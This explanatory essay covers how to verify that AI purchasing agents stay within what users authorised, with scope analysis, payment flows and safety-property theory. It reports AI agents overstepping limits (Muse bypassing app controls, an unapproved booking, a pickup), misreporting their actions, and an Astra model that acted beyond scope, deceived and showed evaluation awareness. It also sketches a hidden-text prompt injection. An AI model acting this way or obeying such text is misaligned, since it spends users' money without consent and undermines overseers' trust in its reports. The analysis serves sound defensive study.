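# How to verify that AI purchasing agents stay within what their users authorised

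## Purchasing agents and the scope of their authority

A purchasing agent is an AI system that can choose goods or services for someone and pay for them. The person or organisation it buys for is the principal. Online shops have recommended products and stored card numbers for decades, but customers have traditionally had to place the order themselves. A purchasing agent can place it for them, and in some products it does so days after the principal gave the instruction, with nobody watching. The industry calls this agentic commerce.

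The principal may be a business rather than a shopper at home. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) describes a Mastercard scheme in which a coffee shop could authorise an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch. Any principal will want to know afterwards whether the agent bought what they authorised, and the seller and the bank may too. The answer depends on exactly what the principal authorised and on who holds which facts about the purchase.

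### From request to payment

ChatGPT Wallet, for example, is a payment feature that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for "dots", its always-on personal agents. It was at first available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The principal adds a card once and then asks the dot to find something. The dot searches, picks a product and goes as far as the checkout, where the principal can review the merchant, the items, the total, the chosen card and any available shipping or recurring-payment terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. The principal approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) confirms that every purchase requires this check.

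After the approval, the card network (Visa, Mastercard or American Express) issues a token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The merchant charges the token, so neither the merchant nor the agent handles the real card number. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy.

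The rest of the process is an ordinary card payment. The merchant passes the token to a payment processor, such as Stripe or Adyen, which handles card payments for shops. The request then travels over the card network to the issuer, usually a bank, which gave the customer the card and accepts or declines the charge. Fraud-screening software may also reject the request, sometimes wrongly, because many shops tuned that software to stop automated buyers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's caution that an approved payment does not necessarily mean a placed order, so customers should look for the shop's own confirmation. The merchant sets the price, ships the goods and handles returns.

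Each of these parties sees only part of the purchase. The provider of the agent (here OpenAI) has the conversation in which the principal said what they wanted. The merchant has the basket, the delivery address and the payment. The issuer usually has the merchant's name, the amount and the time, but no list of items. It can tell that a shoe shop charged $147, but generally not whether the shoes were the right size or whether the customer had asked for shoes at all. Signed mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal authorised, are meant to pass some of this missing information from one party to the next.

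The provider and the principal are easy to run together, since a customer deals with both the agent and the company behind it through one app. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, keeps them apart by the powers they hold. Whoever operates an agent can shut it down. The principal can withdraw its authority to act on their behalf, and may do so while the software keeps running. OpenAI can switch a dot off, but whether that dot may spend $150 on shoes is for the customer to decide. (Whether the law then treats the purchase as the customer's own is a further question.)

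### Which agents ask before they buy

Most consumer shopping products available in late 2026 require the user's approval before they buy anything. ChatGPT Wallet requires it for every purchase. Anthropic's Claude Duet, released as a preview on 21 October, also buys only with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Google's Universal Cart watches prices and stock at several retailers but does not buy automatically, according to Infostart's comparison of holiday shopping tools. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, now allows browser-based agents to submit an order, but only after the buyer confirms it, Inc. Russia reports.

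Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, has a feature called Auto Buy. The customer sets a target price for an item, and the system buys it once the price falls that far, without asking for approval again. Amazon also describes "Scheduled Actions", which notify the customer or add goods to the cart each month but leave the checkout to the customer. Another feature, Buy for Me, is described as handling whole purchases at other retailers using the customer's primary address and credit card. How much an agent does alone therefore depends more on the feature, and often the setting, than on the product.

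On 21 October Walmart announced Agent Profiles, due within a month, which give each outside agent a separate profile in the customer's Walmart account. By default the customer must approve every purchase, but they can instead let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart reserves the right to ask for approval even below the limit, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes a British trial in which the customer confirmed an order of nine small pizzas and an agent then paid for them from a Lloyds bank account, within limits for each transaction and for the month.

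An AI agent may make purchases without permission even if its maker advertises an approval step. Meta's agent, Muse, is supposed to seek approval for purchases, but Infostart relays a report that it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for a Meta employee without permission. The report is second-hand and gives no technical cause, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. It still shows why someone might want to check a particular purchase and not just read the product page.

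The companies expect approvals to become rarer. The Paypers and Asianet Newsable report that OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by spending limit, category or period. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet that he expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. After a thousand approvals, he suggested, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Customers seem less keen. In a YouGov poll of more than 3,000 buyers of clothing and sports goods in the United States and Britain, cited by Inc. Russia, 53% would not let an AI buy for them under any circumstances and only 7% would accept a purchase without prior approval. I would not rely much on the exact figures, because the question was hypothetical and people may well relax once the agents work.

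A user's permission does not oblige a shop to serve the agent. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that Amazon blocks Muse and other outside agents, and that Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not complete a purchase.

User approval changes what a checker has to compare. A user who approves a purchase has seen a specific merchant, basket and total, and the checker can compare the final order with these. But when the agent buys unattended, the user has agreed only to a description, which exists in two versions, and someone must decide whether the purchase fits it.

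### Intended scope and encoded scope

The intended scope is the set of purchases the principal has agreed to, on a reasonable reading of what they said and did. The encoded scope is the set of purchases that the limits permit once someone has written those limits in a form that machines can check. The two sets should match but rarely do, because people leave things unsaid, the available settings cannot express everything they do say, and the software may have restrictions of its own.

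An agent can breach a condition that its user never stated. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, told an agent to secure him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. A human assistant would have guessed that a small company has a budget and asked about it, but an automatic spending check can enforce only a figure that somebody has entered.

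A user can also enter the wrong figure. If a shopper wants to spend at most $150 including tax and delivery, but enters 150 in a field that the software compares only with the item price, the limit will be looser than they intended.

Walmart's rules contain both scopes. The spending limit on an Agent Profile is encoded, so software can compare a $90 order with a $100 limit and reach the same answer every time. Walmart's terms also forbid agents to act beyond the buyer's intent, according to UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for AI agent shopping*. Comparing two numbers can't enforce that rule, because a $90 blender is under the limit whether or not the customer wanted a blender.

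### The running shoes

Suppose a principal gives a purchasing agent this instruction: "one pair of running shoes, size 9, at most $150 delivered, by Friday, no subscription". The agent is to buy unattended. Before it starts, software turns the instruction into five limits:

- the item must be running shoes in size 9;
- the quantity must be one pair;
- the total price, with tax and delivery, must not exceed $150;
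- the permission expires at the end of Friday;
- the shop must appear on a list of approved shops.

The form has no field for subscriptions, so the last two words of the instruction were lost. The principal never mentioned shops; that list is a default setting in the wallet. The encoded scope is the set of purchases that satisfy all five limits. The intended scope has no shop list, and it excludes any purchase that commits the principal to further payments.

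Now take four purchases, all of which would arrive by Friday.

| | Inside the intended scope | Outside the intended scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the encoded scope** | (a) A suitable pair at $147 delivered, from a listed shop | (c) A pair at $145 delivered from a listed shop, with a paid membership that renews |
| **Outside the encoded scope** | (d) A suitable pair within the price limit, from an unlisted shop | (b) A pair at $161 delivered |

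Purchases (a) and (b) are easy to check. Purchase (a) follows the principal's instruction and stays within the encoded limits. Purchase (b) does neither, even if the shoes cost $149 and tax and delivery add the other $12, because the instruction and the encoded limit both refer to the delivered price.

Purchase (c) passes every automatic check because the item, quantity, shop and date are correct and $145 is less than $150. But the shop may have lowered the price because the buyer joins its membership scheme, and the first total does not include the later membership fees. An approval screen that displayed recurring-payment terms would give an attentive principal a chance to catch them, but nobody looks at the screen in an unattended purchase.

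Purchase (d) is the opposite error. The principal would be glad to have the shoes, but the software refuses the order because of a restriction the principal did not ask for. The harm is milder, a missed pair of shoes instead of an unwanted contract, so it is easier to overlook. If the principal had chosen the list themselves to avoid shops they distrust, the unlisted shop would also fall outside the intended scope, and (d) would belong in the same cell as (b).

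The claim "the agent stayed within scope" can therefore refer to either the encoded scope or the intended scope. Anyone with the order data and the five limits can confirm that (c) stayed within the encoded scope, but it fell outside the intended one. Confirming that takes the original instruction and some judgement about what it meant, which is not always easy. For example, a British size 9 shoe is larger than an American size 9, and reasonable people could disagree about whether trail shoes are running shoes.

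If every purchase in the encoded scope were also in the intended scope, passing a check of the encoded limits would settle both questions. Purchase (c) breaks that condition because it is in the encoded scope but not the intended one. A sixth limit forbidding recurring charges would exclude (c) but would not affect (d). Adding shops to the list would allow (d), but it might also let the agent buy from a shop that nobody has vetted.

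The intended scope can also change after the instruction. If the agent shows the principal the $161 pair and the principal knowingly accepts it, the purchase is then within the intended scope. The encoded scope stays the same until someone changes the limit, so the payment may still fail.

An authorised purchase can still be a bad one. The $147 pair in (a) might cost $120 at another shop on the list, or fall apart in a month. The principal would then have reason to complain that the agent shopped badly, but the agent would have stayed within its authority. The $161 pair would be unauthorised even if it were the best shoe on the market for the money, because it costs $11 more than the principal agreed to pay.

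## Overreach, error, hijacking and deliberate misuse

Purchase (c), the $145 shoes with a paid membership attached, could have happened in several ways. The agent might have joined the scheme because the members' discount brought the total under $150. It might have misread the checkout page and ticked the wrong box. Someone might have planted text on the page telling shopping agents to join. Or a thief with the principal's unlocked phone might have asked for the membership. The order record and card bill would look much the same in all these cases.

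An agent overreaches when it acts outside the intended scope in pursuit of its task. It makes a plain error when it gets a fact or a step wrong, and the result serves nobody. It is hijacked when an outsider redirects it, usually through text that it reads. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an agent for a wrongful end. That person may be a stranger who has got into the account, or the user, who might have the agent order goods on a stolen card.

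| | Whose aim the act serves | Are the credentials valid? | What the principal knew | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overreach** | The principal's, as far as the task goes | Yes | The task, but not this step | A limit that covers the step; approval of the specific purchase |
| **Plain error** | Nobody's | Yes | Usually nothing until the charge or the goods arrive | Comparing the order with the shop's records; blocking duplicates |
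| **Hijacking** | The outsider's | Yes | Nothing | Barring outside text from setting off a payment; limits on payees and amounts; approval of the specific purchase |
| **Misuse** | The misuser's | Sometimes genuine, sometimes stolen | Everything, if the principal is the misuser; otherwise often nothing | Identity checks; account limits; refusal by the agent or the shop |

A rule against recurring charges would have blocked the membership whatever the cause, unless the thief could also change the rules. But nobody can write a rule for every bad purchase in advance, so the cause still matters after an incident. Approval is a weaker control than the table suggests. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worry that people will approve requests reflexively if the agent asks about every small action.

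Overreach and error are the easiest to confuse. A hotel booking described in The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* looks like an error. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a software-written summary that nobody checked before publication, a journalist asked Muse for two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed when it had gone through. It had also booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one room to spare him a second bill of about $400. The second room did not help with the task. If Muse booked it because it thought the first payment had failed, correct information would have prevented the mistake. An agent that overreaches can have every fact about the shop and the price right but still lack permission.

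An agent can also misread its own permission. If it makes a purchase because of that mistake, the purchase is still overreach if it served the task, since the definition depends on what the principal agreed to and not on what the agent believed it was allowed to do.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its principal's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same input. Developers label the source of each part and train the model to give the principal's words priority, but this is learned behaviour and sometimes fails. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by putting text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker could post a customer review on the running-shoe page, in white letters on a white background, telling shopping assistants to add a care kit and send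 the parcel to a different address. The attacker needs no password or card number, because the agent can already pay.

Cruder tricks may work too. Bretton Auerbach, the founder of a New York start-up, told CBS News that an agent might mistake a phishing site for a legitimate one and obey large text asking for a credit card number. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* mentions a security researcher who found that an attacker could manipulate Muse into sending a user's voice recordings to the attacker's server. The article doesn't describe the method, so it is evidence that Muse could be hijacked but little else.

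Norm Hardy described the underlying weakness in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. In his example, a compiler, which is a program that translates source code, ran on a computer shared by many customers. It had permission to write in a system directory that also held the billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the bills. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party, takes requests from another, and does not keep track of whose authority each act relies on. A purchasing agent that spends its user's money on instructions from a web page is in the same position.

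Hijacking an agent does not require hidden text. Willison (2026) describes how hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link them to new email addresses. The bot could carry out an account recovery, which the hackers could not do themselves. Willison thinks this barely qualifies as an injection attack, since the hackers simply asked. Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026), quoting 404 Media, adds that the hackers' claims coincided with takeovers of prominent accounts, including those of Sephora and the Obama White House.

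For purchases, the remedy is to tie each payment to something the principal, and only the principal, has authorised. Screening web pages for suspicious wording helps, but an attacker can reword the text. (Attackers can also go after the payment protocols themselves.)

### How an agent comes to overreach

An agent can overreach without an attacker. This usually begins when a user asks for a result and lets the agent decide how to achieve it. The user has left out a limit or has conflicting wishes, and a step outside the intended scope would help the agent finish the task.

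Suppose the principal wants running shoes by Friday and has set a $150 limit. The only suitable pair costs $140, and standard delivery takes until Monday. Express delivery costs $25, which breaks the limit, but it is free for members, and the first month's membership costs $5. Joining would get the shoes delivered on time for $145. A careful assistant would report that the principal's wishes conflict and ask which one matters more. An agent whose training rewarded completed orders may join, particularly since the encoded limits do not cover subscriptions.

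The best-tested example of this pattern involves an agent reading messages rather than making purchases. Reuters worked with staff of the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, on an investigation that The Straits Times carried as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed the tool that Meta provides for connecting apps and used permissions from its initial setup instead. It read the phone's notifications, and on the laptop it combined screenshots with accessibility features that Apple built for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

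The testers had asked for the messages, so Muse was not disobeying them. But to complete the task, it used permissions in a way that the person who granted them might not have foreseen. Apple then restricted the accessibility features, which blocked this method on Macs without any change to Muse.

An internal Meta post gives a less certain example. *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments* (BOL News, retelling Reuters) says that Muse reportedly got round its safety restrictions and exposed a user's iCloud photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

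### The Davos speaking slot

Sebastian Heyneman's $30,000 speaking slot at Davos, reported by CBS News from a New York Times story, fits the pattern of overreach. He asked an AI agent to get him a slot, apparently without making his budget a condition of the task, so a slot with a fee still met the request. The agent came from Tasklet, which makes software that automates routine business work. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that problems like this can arise when a prompt gives conflicting instructions, but this is a general explanation, not a finding about Heyneman's prompt.

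CBS News does not quote the instruction or establish whether anyone paid the fee. Both details affect the diagnosis. If Heyneman had written "whatever it costs", the slot would arguably have been within the scope he intended, even if he disliked the bill. If the agent had only agreed to the fee by email, a spending limit on a payment card would not have prevented the commitment, because the limit applies only when someone tries to charge the card. Preventing it would have required someone to approve the agreement before the agent made it.

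### The keyboard sale

The Muse incident of September 2026 involved a sale, not a purchase, but it is much better documented. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber in Toronto, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle his listings there. According to NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, a buyer named Usman agreed a price with Robb's account, received an address and arrived a few hours later with his wife and daughter. He believed throughout that he was talking to Robb. When he wrote that he was outside, the account replied that it was there too, although Robb was out. Usman left after about 20 minutes, and the account later sent him an apology with an invented excuse.

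Robb first said that he had not approved the deal or the sharing of his address. On 28 September, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. Screenshots could not settle the question. Mint pointed out that this would take a log or an explanation from Meta.

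Robb then reviewed the activity with Meta. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had entered the address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which covered a reply template containing the address. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

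Both men can be right, because the messages were inside the encoded scope but the pickup was outside the intended one, if Robb's account of his expectations is accurate. The pickup would then be the same type of overreach as the shoes with the membership. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), the company's safeguards include a separate agent that checks what Muse does against the permissions the user has granted. Such a check would pass a message that "Allow Always" permits.

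The reply "Yep I'm here!" was an error made in the course of overreach, and a clearer permission prompt would not have prevented it. TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* quotes a later message in which Muse wrote that it could not verify whether Robb was at home.

Some of the story is well supported. The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and spoke to the buyer, and Robb himself reported the "Allow Always" setting, which weakened his first version. Other details come only from him. NTV reports his claim that he told Muse to stop sharing the address, then had friends test it, and it sent the address to five people. If this is accurate, it is the most worrying part of the affair, because Robb had by then explicitly stated the missing limit. The standing permission may have stayed in effect despite the instruction to stop, but nobody has published the records that would show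 this.

### The Airbnb booking

The report of Muse's Airbnb booking comes from the same Reuters investigation. Its reporters reviewed more than two dozen internal Meta posts about unwanted actions, and one employee's post described the booking. The published account of the booking is one sentence long and gives neither the price nor the instruction given to Muse. Meta called the examples in the investigation "isolated incidents". The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* adds that most of the reported problems are understood to relate to a bug that has since been fixed, but does not identify which ones.

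The approval step may have failed, or the employee may have approved something without realising what it covered. Part of the booking may also have been fictitious, since other employees in the same investigation complained that Muse had told them about transactions that never took place. The booking would look like overreach if the employee had asked Muse to plan a trip, and it would be an error if Muse had misread a date or a tap on the screen. The post is a reason to test the approval step, but it doesn't support putting the booking in any row of the table.

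### Hard cases

A vague instruction can make a purchase hard to classify. Suppose a user tells an agent to "get my sister something nice for about $100", and it buys a $108 scarf that the sister hates. The user regrets the instruction, but the purchase was still within the scope they intended when they gave it. A reasonable person who heard the request beforehand would have accepted $108, but probably not $180. The scope also depends on what the agent already knew about the user. If it had stored a note that the sister is allergic to wool, a wool scarf would be outside the scope even though the instruction never mentioned wool. Reasonable people would disagree about some purchases, perhaps those around $130, and an agent could avoid most of those disputes by asking the user first.

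Persuasive advertising is harder to classify because, like hijacking, it serves an outsider's aim. Suppose a shop's page explains, truthfully, that a $148 shoe lasts twice as long as a $120 one, and the agent picks the more expensive pair. That isn't hijacking, because the seller gave a reason relevant to what the principal wants and the agent weighed it. If the same honest page leads the agent to add $30 insoles that nobody asked for, the agent has overreached, though the seller encouraged it. Hidden text ordering shopping agents to choose the $148 pair would be hijacking even if every claim about the shoe were true, because it replaces the principal's criteria rather than helping the agent apply them. Copy that is visible and accurate but written to exploit a quirk in how language models choose is not clearly either legitimate persuasion or hijacking. A checker may not need to classify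 the insole purchase, since a one-item limit would block it whatever the cause.

A user may also falsely blame the agent for a purchase. CBS News reports that American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges due to "AI agent error", while Infostart notes that the ordinary protection against unauthorised charges may not apply when the user permitted the spending. A customer who regrets a purchase therefore has a motive to call it the agent's mistake. If they knowingly approved the purchase and lie about it, the customer is at fault, not the agent. To the card issuer, this looks the same as overreach, because in both cases the customer disowns a valid payment.

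Most people who wrongly deny giving permission are probably not lying, though. Robb's first account was incomplete, and he corrected it himself. Jason Aten, a writer for Inc., insists that he never allowed Muse to read his text messages. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he found Muse syncing his Mac's message database, up to row 187,462. According to Volný's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Meta says Muse cannot access the messages unless the user changes two separate settings. Volný lists a forgotten permission, an interface fault, a misreading of the database and a genuine bug as possible explanations, and concludes that only a forensic examination or a repeat of the incident could distinguish between them.

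When asked, Muse gave the explanation that it had read notification banners on the screen, but Singleton acknowledged that this explanation was wrong. An agent's account of its own conduct is more text from the same model, so an investigator needs records that neither the agent nor the user can rewrite.

### Whether "goal-directed" implies intent

By definition, an agent that overreaches is acting in pursuit of its task, which can sound like a claim that the agent wanted something.

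On a behavioural reading, an agent's conduct is goal-directed if it adapts to circumstances in ways that keep leading to the same result. For example, an agent buying shoes tries another shop when the first has no size 9, and stops searching when the principal cancels the task. A tester can examine this without any theory of the agent's mind by running the same purchase many times in a copy of the shop, then removing the members' discount to see whether the agent still joins. If it stops joining, the discount explains the membership. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and argued that having beliefs and desires is little more than behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing them.

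On the opposing view, an agent pursues an end only if it represents that end and chooses the act as a means to it. Otherwise a thermostat would pursue warmth, and an agent that ticks the membership box because most checkouts in its training data had it ticked would be hard to tell from one that joined to get the discount. The difference also matters in practice. We judge an employee who knows the spending limit and works around it more harshly than one who never heard of it, partly because the first is likely to work around the next limit too.

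A purchase can be classified by the agent's behaviour, without judging its intentions. The reviewer of the shoe order needs to know whether the principal had agreed to the membership and whether it helped to complete the order. Intent matters more to a developer deciding whether to trust the agent with a larger budget, because an agent that recognises a limit and evades it needs a different fix from one that never registered the limit.

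### Why fraud controls can miss overreach

Fraud controls on card payments were developed to catch a stranger using somebody else's card. They look for signs that the payer is not the cardholder, such as an unfamiliar device, a wrong security code, a delivery address far from home or a burst of purchases within minutes. These signs are usually absent when an agent overreaches, because the cardholder's own agent pays with a valid token and has the goods sent to the cardholder's home. The issuer normally cannot see that the purchase does not match the user's instruction.

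Better protection of the credentials does not change this. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can pay with a one-time card from Link, Stripe's wallet, which serves the same purpose as the tokens in ChatGPT Wallet. The card is a sensible defence against theft, but it does not stop the agent from paying for a hotel room the user did not want.

Software that learns from past fraud is also limited by its examples, which come largely from payments that customers reported as fraudulent. A customer whose own agent overspent may instead return the goods, argue with the shop or accept the charge, so few such cases will reach the training data under a label that distinguishes them from theft. Hijacking is somewhat easier to catch, because the money or the parcel may go somewhere unusual. The software is most likely to flag overreach when the amount is large. A $30,000 charge on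 a card that normally pays for office supplies would probably prompt a review, but a $5 membership from a shop the customer already uses almost certainly would not.

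## Whether a good disposition counts as a safety property

If neither the fraud software nor the wallet's limits would catch an unauthorised $5 membership, the user depends on the agent not to join one. Providers offer some reassurance by training their models to stay within what the user has authorised and by publishing test results. That training gives the agent a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Even a good disposition is not what computer scientists call a safety property, which requires that a system never do a particular thing. How far the user can still rely on the agent's disposition depends on the evidence for it and on the other controls the purchase has to pass.

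### What a safety property is

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two types of property one might want to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport was writing about programs that run several processes at once, whose steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all. He warned that such a program would probably contain subtle errors that caused occasional mysterious failures unless somebody had proved it correct.

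Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, each produced from the last by a single step. (A run that ends just repeats its final state.) A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Call the property P, a run σ, and the first i states of that run σᵢ. Then P is a safety property if it meets this condition:

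> For every run σ that is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by β is not in P, whatever the continuation β.

A run that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, if the rule is that the agent never pays more than $150 for the shoes, a run breaks it when a larger payment goes through. A refund a week later returns the money, but the run still includes the payment.

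"The agent eventually orders suitable shoes" is a liveness property, because however long the agent has searched without success, it might still order a pair later. Adding a Friday deadline turns this into a safety property, because once Friday has passed without an order, no later order can satisfy it.

An agent that never buys anything satisfies every spending limit, so safety alone is not enough for the user. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The user wants the agent both to avoid bad purchases (safety) and to eventually buy what they asked for (liveness).

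### Proving that a spending limit holds

For simple software, a programmer can prove a safety property. Suppose the agent cannot pay directly and must send each payment to a small program that holds the card token. The program keeps a running total, s, starting at zero. It releases a payment of x dollars only if s + x is at most 150, and then adds x to s.

The proof follows Lamport's pattern of showing that the rule holds at the start and that no single step can break it. The total starts at $0, which is below the $150 limit. A payment raises the total to s + x, which the program has just checked against the limit, and no other step changes the total. The total therefore never exceeds $150, even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

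The proof covers only the program, so it assumes that the agent has no other way to pay and that the merchant charges exactly the amount the program released. It also assumes that the comparison and the update happen as one indivisible step, because otherwise two orders placed together could both pass against the same old total. If any of these assumptions is false, the principal can still lose more than $150.

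The rule "the agent never buys outside the intended scope" also has the form of a safety property. Alpern and Schneider require only that the bad event be discrete, and each unwanted purchase happens at a definite moment. But the intended scope depends on facts about the principal that no part of the payment system stores, so nobody can write a small program to enforce this rule, as they can for the $150 limit.

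### How a disposition differs

Dispositions are conditional. An agent with a good disposition will usually respect its user's limits in conditions like those of its training, but it may behave differently elsewhere.

The safety property covers every run the agent could produce, so a single purchase outside the scope proves that the agent lacks it. The agent may still have a good disposition, just as an honest person may once have told a lie. A thousand purchases inside the scope are good evidence of that disposition, but they cannot establish the safety property.

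A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. This is one obstacle to proving a safety property of the model directly, because the distribution normally gives every piece some chance, however small, including the pieces that would spell out an order for the wrong goods. Unless the surrounding software removes the unlikely options, the claim that the model will never write such an order is strictly false.

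Turning off the agent's randomness would not help much. The agent could still read any of an unlimited number of web pages, and no current method can prove that a large model will respond to all of them as its user would want. People therefore have to judge an agent's disposition from samples of its behaviour.

### The argument for relying on training

The case for trusting an agent's disposition has three premises:

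- the developer trained the agent to respect its user's limits;
- the agent respects those limits in tests;
- the purchases it makes in use will resemble the tests.

The conclusion is that the agent will stay within scope. People often reason this way, as when they board a bus driven by a stranger who has passed a driving test. The argument is inductive, so it can support only the weaker conclusion that the agent will usually stay within scope. How often it does so depends on how well the premises hold.

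Developers can only train a disposition into a model indirectly, by rewarding good behaviour in practice tasks, and the model may learn anything that would have earned the same rewards. Suppose every bad purchase in training exceeded a stated limit on price or quantity. An agent that learned to stay within what the user agreed to would score the same as one that learned only to stay within the stated limits. The two agents would differ on purchase (c), the $145 shoes with a renewing membership, because it exceeds no stated limit.

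Rewards can also conflict with each other, and OpenAI met this problem in September 2026.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that the model did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

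Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model was better at finishing difficult work and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing the task. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

A purchasing agent would face this conflict constantly. The principal wants the agent to try another shop if one has sold out of size 9, but to stop if the only suitable pair costs $161, which is over the $150 limit. Training that rewards persistence without distinguishing between these obstacles could increase both completed orders and overreach.

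In these remarks, Jain did not say how often the model overstepped, and nothing suggests that the tests focused on shopping. The episode somewhat supports the argument for reliance, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public had the model. But it also shows that a model's disposition can get worse from one version to the next while the model becomes more capable. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression, so the company apparently did not yet know which part of the training was responsible.

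OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. A purchasing agent with that habit might tell its user that their shoes will arrive on Friday without mentioning that Friday delivery required a membership.

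### What good test results show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more directly relevant to shopping, because GPT-6 Astra powers dots, the agents that use ChatGPT Wallet. The card describes the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's coding agent, it received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In realistic browsing and office settings, it was also significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

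These results are encouraging, but they only compare agents. A user deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a card also needs to know how often it still makes an unauthorised transaction, and knowing that it is less likely to do so than Sol doesn't give them that rate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite ranking for the same two models on a different task. It ran them in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gap may reflect skill, because a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail. AISI also ran the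 exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they are a poor guide to the finished product but a reasonable way to examine the model's own disposition.

For purchases, AISI's account of the model's reasoning is more worrying than the percentages. Astra sometimes concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A purchasing agent could reason the same way and add $30 insoles to an order for shoes.

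OpenAI and AISI can both be right, because they tested the model under different conditions. A good disposition under some conditions may not carry over to others.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. A mock shop might have an odd web address, only round-number prices and no customer reviews. An agent that behaves well because it has noticed these clues may behave worse in a real shop. According to findings that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra.

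Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and a model might attack a company it thinks is simulated when it would leave a real one alone. Testers can look for signs of awareness in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over that text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

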